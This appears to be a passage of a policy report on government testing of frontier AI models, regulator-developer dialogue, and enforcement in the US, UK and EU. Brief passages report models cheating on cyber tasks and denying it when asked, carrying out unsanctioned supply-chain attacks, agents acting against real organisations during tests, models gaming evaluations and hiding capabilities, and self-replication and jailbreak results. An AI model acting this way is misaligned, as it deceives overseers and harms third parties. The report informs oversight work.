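| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |

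CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. To measure censorship, CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI also reported that the model had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, had in its first month.

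In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI based this on an overall capability score covering a suite of benchmarks. The scale resembles chess ratings. A lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by:

10^(D / 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance, and a model 200 points ahead has about a 76% chance. Evaluators can use the score to estimate when an American model had the ability that a Chinese one has now, and express the gap in months.

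A critic can object that these evaluations also served a trade rivalry. The May 2026 agreements list understanding "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes. Download counts measure commercial success, and the censorship test looks only for one government's talking points, so it couldn't have detected a slant towards Washington's. The centre called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, although Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. In July 2026, MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the administration was considering sanctions over claims that Chinese firms had distilled American models, meaning they had trained their own models on the American models' output.

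David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argued that any rules on Chinese open models should address security risks and not protect American companies from competition, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

The scores are more credible than the framing. The centre published results that embarrassed American companies, including Kimi K2 Thinking's narrow lead over GPT-5 in competition mathematics and its wider lead over Claude Opus 4 in science. Censorship is a fair concern for a business choosing a model. Chinese models dominate the public record partly because anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the result, while American developers share their unreleased models on terms they help to write. Even so, the public has received detailed and mostly unflattering government reports on Chinese models and much less on American ones.

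### UK AISI's record

By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. Its trends report gave results for the best model at each date and did not rank companies. Most figures are based on ten attempts at each task. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. On 11 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, though the tests used simplified versions of the real steps.

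The institute also tests how well people do tasks with a model's help. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the institute reported that novices with a model also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

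The institute has published tests of named models since 2024. The models in its 2026 tests include Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its newest test uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, an earlier test, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for an attacker, and its defences include automated protection on each machine. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems.

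Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed on UK AISI's hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which an ordinary criminal could afford. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

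The institute listed many caveats, including that the network had no human defenders and lacked some protections that modern Windows systems offer, and that the models ran without their safeguards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This undercuts the claim that the network was well defended, at least at its edge, but the models still had to get through the inner defences.

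Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, soon responded to the result by telling organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix security flaws within hours. It also warned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

UK AISI also shares its findings with developers, as the credits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 documents indicate. Its trends report describes working with developers to find and fix flaws in safeguards as a key part of its work, and links the large rise in resistance to biological jailbreaks partly to companies' efforts to find and fix them quickly. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the institute, because the companies were also training their models differently and adding their own filters. Safeguards remained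 much easier to bypass for many requests outside biology, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

Some of its 2026 findings are about how models behave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. In simulations published in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

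Government laboratories are evidently no safer than companies' by default. In August, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

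The British institute has a solid technical record, but its access to models is less secure. In September 2026 it disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. News outlets reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

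### Whether two governments get the same answer

The Kimi K3 test is the clearest recent example of two governments' institutes testing the same model. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine into a working attack. They also ran The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated corporate network, with the usual budget of 100 million tokens.

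| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open model in June 2026) | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is too large to be luck. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is much less certain, because with 41 tasks the margin of error on a score of 32% could be as much as 14 points. The network test results fit the same ranking, which makes it more plausible. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks when told to and given initial access.

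The two institutes published one set of results, so the exercise shows that they can agree on a method but not whether they would have reached the same answer separately. Their separate tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro are better evidence on that question. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while UK AISI, which tested it along with GLM-5.2, reported that the two matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

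Both estimates put the model less than a year behind, but the British figure covers only cyber skills, while the American one combines several fields. The British institute also found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen during most of 2025. Differences in which closed models count as the frontier could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The difference matters to officials who want to know when criminals will be able to download a capability that only a few companies now have, because four months leaves half as much time to prepare as eight. Publishing both estimates with their methods is more useful than agreeing on one number in private.

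### Whether the results reach the public

The American centre's public reports stopped in June 2026 while officials implemented the new executive order, which gave security agencies a larger role in testing models. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more control over evaluation, and were annoyed that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI sided with the centre and praised its skills. That praise may be accurate, but the company may well also prefer a civilian tester it already knows to an intelligence agency.

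During the halt, the centre still published its joint assessment with a British partner of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July and updated it in August. That month, members of Congress began to ask why the other reports had stopped. Journalists and campaigners have also had trouble learning about the rules for testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents on its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

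The centre's leadership was unstable over the same period. The White House removed Collin Burns in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quoted a department official who said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. It was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws across agencies.

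The American centre is also short of money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million, because it included half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and British funding at almost six times that. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and just under $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. A bill before the House of Representatives would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million, the most its sponsors could propose under a committee's spending ceiling.

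In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which in his view justifies secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

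Closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A tester with direct access to the White House might have had more say over the restrictions on Anthropic's models. But an office that depends on the president's favour has more reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. By November the centre's budget had not grown and its reports had not resumed.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the purpose of the government's tests becomes unclear if the largest companies hire their own evaluators with the government's encouragement.

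UK AISI is not independent of politicians either, because it is a directorate of a government department. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with American companies and the White House, since both can affect its access. Its recent conduct is still reassuring, because it published the unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra in the weeks when that access was in doubt, and it had already disclosed its own agents' misconduct. However, it withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, and its trends report left out the names of the models with the weakest safeguards, so readers have to take part of the record on trust.

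## Talks between regulators and developers as a first step

The agreements that let governments test unreleased models grew out of conversations between officials and companies. Some argue that governments should have such conversations before they make any rules.

Regulator-developer dialogue means regular talks between officials and AI companies that impose no duty on the companies. A one-off summit doesn't qualify. Companies can decline questions or stop attending without breaking any law, and officials don't have to act on what they hear.

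| Kind of contact | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials and developers, repeatedly and usually in private | Each side learns what the other knows |
| Lobbying | A company or its agents, when they choose | The company tries to win a particular decision |
| Public consultation | Anyone who sends in comments | Officials collect views on a draft or a question |
| Negotiated rules | A committee of affected groups | The committee agrees on the text of a rule |

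Dialogue and rulemaking overlap in practice, because an engineer can explain a test result and argue for a weaker rule in the same meeting. They differ most in what outsiders can see. A US agency that drafts a regulation normally has to publish the draft, take comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, while the only record of a dialogue is the notes that participants decide to keep.

Some arrangements are only partly dialogue. The European Union's "technical compliance dialogues" with AI companies began after the companies' legal duties took effect. The EU's AI law also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under officials' supervision. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), the law creates a space for lawyers and engineers to work together but does not address the communication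 gap between them.

### The argument for talking first

Officials know less about frontier models than developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers keep private much of what they know about training data, safety problems and internal test results. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn that these models exist, so they may not know whom to ask.

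Officials in this position could easily write the wrong measure into law. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had named a hacking benchmark as the trigger for a security review. Models were still poor at hacking then, so legislators would probably have picked an easy benchmark. By 2026 every frontier model would have triggered the review, and officials would have learned nothing from the result.

This is a good reason to keep specific measures of danger out of early laws, but a weaker reason to avoid requiring companies to disclose what they know, because officials need only a rough idea of what to ask for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended this kind of evidence-generating policy under the motto "trust but verify".

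Regulators who want to learn before acting face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge of the University of Aston described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but can't tell what effects it will have. By the time the effects are visible, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government could fairly easily restrict an open-weight model with strong hacking skills before its release, but nobody can recall the files after thousands of people have downloaded them.

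Talks might help with the Collingridge dilemma by giving officials knowledge while control is still easy. But developers can't foresee all the effects of their models either, and long talks use up the period in which control is easy. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That favours talks over a detailed licensing law, but it equally favours a short reporting duty with an expiry date, which a legislature could drop if it proved useless.

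A second reason to begin with talks is that developers may speak freely only if they can't be penalized for what they say. There is a precedent in aviation, where pilots have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. But a government that has no power to penalize AI developers can't offer them this incentive, and it can't remove their other reasons for silence, such as rivals, lawsuits and bad press.

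Supporters also expect talks to give officials the skills and shared methods that later rules will need. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the term "interactional expertise", from the sociology of science, for knowing enough to discuss a field credibly without being able to do the work. People acquire it largely by talking to practitioners. The paper argues that AI governance relies on it, and that this expertise starts to become inadequate once models can game evaluations and conceal their capabilities. At that point, even an open developer may not know what its model can do. Officials then need colleagues who can build and run tests, as UK AISI's staff do, which people can't learn from meetings alone.

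The last argument for talking first is that waiting does less harm than a bad rule. A bad rule can be hard to remove because companies hire staff and design products around it, and the largest may come to like it if it burdens their smaller rivals. Whether waiting does less harm depends on the rule and on what happens during the wait. Suppose an early rule would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost $100 billion. Delaying the rule by a year would then cost $1 billion on average, far more than half a dozen companies would spend on filing reports. But a licensing system that held up useful products across the economy could easily cost more than $1 billion. Rules are also easier to remove than this argument implies, at least in the United States, where Trump repealed Biden's order on AI within 15 months of its signing.

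### The argument against

Developers have an incentive to describe safeguards that worked and leave out those that failed, so regulators who rely on their accounts will tend to overestimate how well the safeguards work.

The best-known answer comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and move up a pyramid of sanctions only if a company fails to cooperate. The sanctions run from warning letters through fines and criminal charges to suspension and then loss of the company's licence. When the company cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. Most contact stays at the bottom of the pyramid, where persuasion works because the company knows that harsher sanctions can follow.

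A simple repeated game shows what this depends on. Suppose a company gains G in every round of talks in which it hides bad news. In each round there is a chance q that officials notice. If they do, they apply sanctions that cost the company L in every later round. The company values each round at a fraction δ of the one before it. Honesty is then the better policy if:

δ × q × L ≥ (1 − δ) × G

Because the chance of detection and the size of the sanction multiply, the company gains nothing from honesty if either is zero. If G and L are equal and δ is 0.9, officials need only an 11% chance of noticing dishonesty. If the industry changes so fast that the company cares half as much about each successive round, δ is 0.5 and officials must notice every time. The game leaves out important factors, such as employees with a conscience and officials who make mistakes, but it explains why dialogue is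 fragile when officials can't detect or punish dishonesty.

A government without an AI licensing law may have other sanctions, such as the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. But improvised sanctions are a poor basis for persuading companies, which can't tell what conduct would have avoided them.

Critics also fear that talks will be the only step taken, because companies can ask for more time to let them work and legislators can point to them as proof of action. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued instead that first steps would create pressure to close loopholes and stop companies from free-riding on others' efforts. A duty to notify the government of a large training run might become a duty to assess its risks, and later a requirement to get approval.

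The record since then is mixed. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. EU and Californian law now refer to such frameworks, so a voluntary step did lead to a legal one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

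The standard was demanding for a young industry, and the scores assess only what companies wrote. But the wording matters more once a law refers to it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment.

Closeness can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers government action to serve its own interests. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. Companies often promote their own internal practices as the standard, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*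 (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that capture can happen without corruption. An official who talks mostly to engineers at five companies may sincerely come to see AI as those engineers do. Small developers, civil rights groups and people harmed by AI are absent from these conversations.

Formal rulemaking doesn't solve this problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee, who found in 2006 that US agencies changed their rules more in response to comments from business than to comments from others. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the right to sue. It is a good remedy for capture, but a company will say less in front of a group that may sue it. A government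 could include outsiders in discussions of testing methods and exclude them when a company describes an unfixed security flaw.

The last objection is that models improve faster than talks proceed. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls the lag between laboratories and governments the "pacing problem". UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every eight months. At that rate, if a government and a company took a year to agree on a test of hacking skill, models would be handling tasks nearly three times as long by the time they agreed. Yet legislation is usually slower. The EU agreed on its AI law in 2024 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Officials who already meet a company regularly can raise a new problem within days, although the company can take as long as it likes to answer.

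### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information on risks with governments and other companies, and protecting models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft. The commitments came out of talks, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

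Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
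| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; 8 companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 companies |
| Reporting capabilities | 16 of 16 companies |

The companies did best where compliance was easy or good for business. Every company reported what its models could do, which also promotes the models. All 16 met the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. However, the scorers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared such information, through their 2024 agreements with the institute. For this promise, general talks seem to have mattered much less than a specific agreement with a body that could test models.

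A score of zero can mean that a company kept its promise without publishing the evidence, which is plausible for security measures. The commitments were also vague, and the two people who scored every item separately agreed on only 76% of items at first, compared with about half if they had scored at random. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, even the high scores don't show that the promises changed the companies' behavior much.

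Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. In terms of the game above, both the sanction and the chance of detection were close to zero. The commitments did lead to an order from Biden in October 2023 that required the developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump later repealed that order, but the promises formally remained, and the White House obtained a new set of voluntary promises from company leaders in September 2026.

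### Access to models in Britain and the EU

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute still couldn't test most leading models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such access. Companies complained about having to satisfy a different tester in every country. The summit had not settled what access the institute would get or when, which made it easy for companies to delay testing they had agreed to in principle.

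Access improved later that year without any new legal power, and the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By then the British institute had a sizeable technical staff and could offer to find flaws that companies wanted to fix. American companies had also signed agreements with their own government, which made joint testing easier. These causes are hard to separate, but the British case is the best evidence that talks can produce real testing without sanctions, even though the institute's access remains insecure.

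In the EU, by contrast, providers of the most advanced models had legal duties from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says that during that year its AI Office received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues with them. It calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its powers to demand information, test models and impose fines for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, though, unusually, everyone knew in advance when the upper levels would become available.

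In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler described that year's supervision as "very cooperative". He represents providers, so he had reason to welcome a gentle approach. Because the Commission has declined to say what it learned, outsiders can't tell how much the companies improved their practices.

The AI Office turned to formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its investigatory powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of these requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. A second set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews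 report, described requests to those two companies after their models had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos shows the limits of talking without usable powers. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet held concrete talks about access to its models, while OpenAI had offered access to a new model unprompted. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, then obtained access at the start of June. Soon afterwards the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's latest models, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful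 model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it. The US ban therefore caused part of the delay, and European penalties on Anthropic would not have lifted it.

The EU's sanctions also depend on its ability to notice problems, because large fines have little effect on a company that expects not to be caught. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the whole AI Office at about 125 people and quoted Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, on the need for more technical staff.

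### Drug trials and the 737 MAX

US drug regulation has a well-developed system of talks. Before testing a new drug on people, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a meeting, which the agency aims to hold within 60 days. The company sends its questions and data in advance. FDA scientists comment on the planned trial, and the agency writes official minutes. At another important meeting, before the large final trials, the two sides discuss how many patients to enrol and what result would count as success. The company doesn't have to follow the advice, but it knows that the same agency will later decide whether it can sell the drug.

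These meetings help the company avoid spending years on a trial that the FDA would reject, and they let the FDA ask for better evidence before the trial begins. The FDA also gets the detailed data after the trial, so its statisticians can redo the company's analysis.

The comparison with drug regulation gives only limited support for starting with talks, because the modern system of meetings grew up under laws in which Congress had already required companies to show that drugs were safe (1938) and that they worked (1962). The system is evidence for talking before a trial, but it is little evidence for talking before there are any rules. An AI regulator would also have trouble copying it, because nobody has settled what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe.

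Even the FDA can get too close to a company. In 2021 it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the main trial proved the drug worked. In 2022 a congressional investigation found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and not properly recorded all their contacts. Rules on minutes and outside advice exposed the problem but didn't prevent the approval.

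In aircraft certification, the FAA has gone further than talks with manufacturers. It has long let their employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf because it lacks the staff to do them all. At Boeing, these employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

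The House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that delegation had created conflicts of interest. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines.

The FAA had strong sanctions, since no airliner can fly passengers without its approval. In the game above, L was enormous and q was small. The case is a problem for any simple reading of responsive regulation, because a pyramid of sanctions doesn't help a regulator that isn't told about a problem and can't find it on its own. Boeing's engineers and the FAA talked constantly, but the FAA had handed over much of the checking that would have let it test what it heard, so the case is not evidence against talks as such. An AI regulator that depends on developers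 to run the tests and interpret the results would be in a similar position.

### When rivals attend together

Joint meetings are efficient because several companies can compare methods and a regulator needs to explain a problem only once. But they also bring competitors together, and US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, with no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. The presence of officials doesn't protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

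On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly said they agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all US subscribers.

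*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company slowing its own work for safety's sake but object to rivals agreeing to do so. The plaintiffs also do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their theory, a regulator could safely meet one developer at a time or hear several developers ask for a law, but developers could not safely agree among themselves how fast to go.

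Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption. Public statements of agreement are weaker evidence of a pact than a signed document or a private meeting. But even a failed lawsuit could make companies' lawyers more cautious about joint safety talks.

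Separate meetings with each company take more time but avoid most of the antitrust risk. Officials can collect problems from each company and publish the common ones without naming anyone. A meeting of all the companies could stick to testing methods, with a published agenda and no discussion of prices or release dates. If the US government wants companies to act together, it can use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The procedure is slow, but it would partly address the objection of the plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements".

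Europe's competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, and the European Commission enforces it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the main laboratories on pacing the technology's growth. These talks would touch on the same subject as the American case, so the Commission would need to clarify which commitments companies could lawfully make.

### Conditions under which talks led further

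Talks led to tests or duties when officials could offer something companies wanted. The British institute could find flaws in their models, and the FDA's advice can help a company avoid a failed trial. The 2023 commitments gave companies good publicity for signing, but they gained little more by keeping their promises.

Talks were also more useful when officials could check what companies told them. UK AISI tests models itself, and the FDA examines trial data. The FAA had far more power than UK AISI but much worse information about the system it was reviewing, MCAS. A government deciding what to fund first might therefore do better to hire people who can test models than to draft penalties, although it will eventually need penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate.

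A fixed date for the start of enforcement is a promising third condition, but the evidence so far comes from one case. The EU's deadline meant that companies could not expect informal talks to go on forever, and within weeks the AI Office used its new powers on companies that had ignored the talks. But the EU had passed its law before the cooperation year began. No example here shows a government starting with talks alone and then, on schedule, passing a law that the talks had shaped. Biden's order came closest. It was issued only three months after the first promises, and it had been revoked by the end of January 2025.

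Written records matter mainly because staff leave, and an unwritten agreement is easy to drop once the people who made it are gone. The American testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The FDA keeps minutes, so a new reviewer can pick up where the last one stopped. AI regulators could keep similar minutes of each meeting, including the questions a company declined to answer, and publish a version without the trade secrets.

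## Forms of light-touch relationship

In a light-touch relationship, government learns about or influences AI models without having to approve them. Talks with developers can lead to arrangements that have fixed procedures but stop short of licensing. These arrangements differ mainly in who starts the test, what the government sees, who learns the result, and what happens after a bad one.

| Arrangement | Who starts the test | What the government sees | Who learns the result | What follows a bad one |
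|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement, as with UK AISI or CAISSI | Either side, with the developer's consent | The version of the model that the developer supplies | Testers and developer, sometimes the public | The developer decides |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The developer, by asking | The model, for up to 30 days | Officials, who choose what to share with the developer | The order sets no consequence |
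| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The company, by hiring an auditor | Nothing, unless someone chooses to share it | The company's board | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
| Self-regulatory body, as in US securities trading | The body, on a schedule or after a complaint | The body's rules, cases and records | The body and the company, and the public if there is a penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with a right of appeal |

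An arrangement can be strict in one respect and loose in another. The accord covers biological and chemical risks and continues after a model's release, while the review under the order applies only to models with strong cyber capabilities. But the review gives officials a model to examine, which the accord does not.

### Review before release

The June 2026 White House order told several agencies to design a voluntary review for covered frontier models, which officials identify with a classified cyber test. Under section 3(b), a developer whose model qualifies can let officials examine it for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets and limit who handles the model. Developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

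The 30-day window comes before the developer gives the model to partners, not before public release, as news reports often describe it. A company that planned to supply partners on 1 September and the public on 1 October could give officials access on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, and the section has no procedure for officials who need longer.

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quoted Politico's description of the cut as a victory for the industry. Thirty days is short for the hardest tests, in which a single successful run can take nearly two days. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review may be too short to reveal risks and that developers may decline to take part. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about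 models would attract attackers.

The choice of partners matters because early access gives an organisation time to fix its software before attackers get similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that, before the order, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that were to get Anthropic's Mythos model, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post account cited there, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, and the episode damaged security agencies' trust in Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off one telecommunications company when the government asked. The order gives officials a say in such lists, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners and gives rejected organisations no way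 to object.

Section 3(c) of the order explicitly bars mandatory licences, preclearance and permits, but this bar limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into a licence would need to sue under some other law.

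The agencies finished the framework for the review by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House had invited companies to a meeting about it, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and nobody outside knew what standards companies had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

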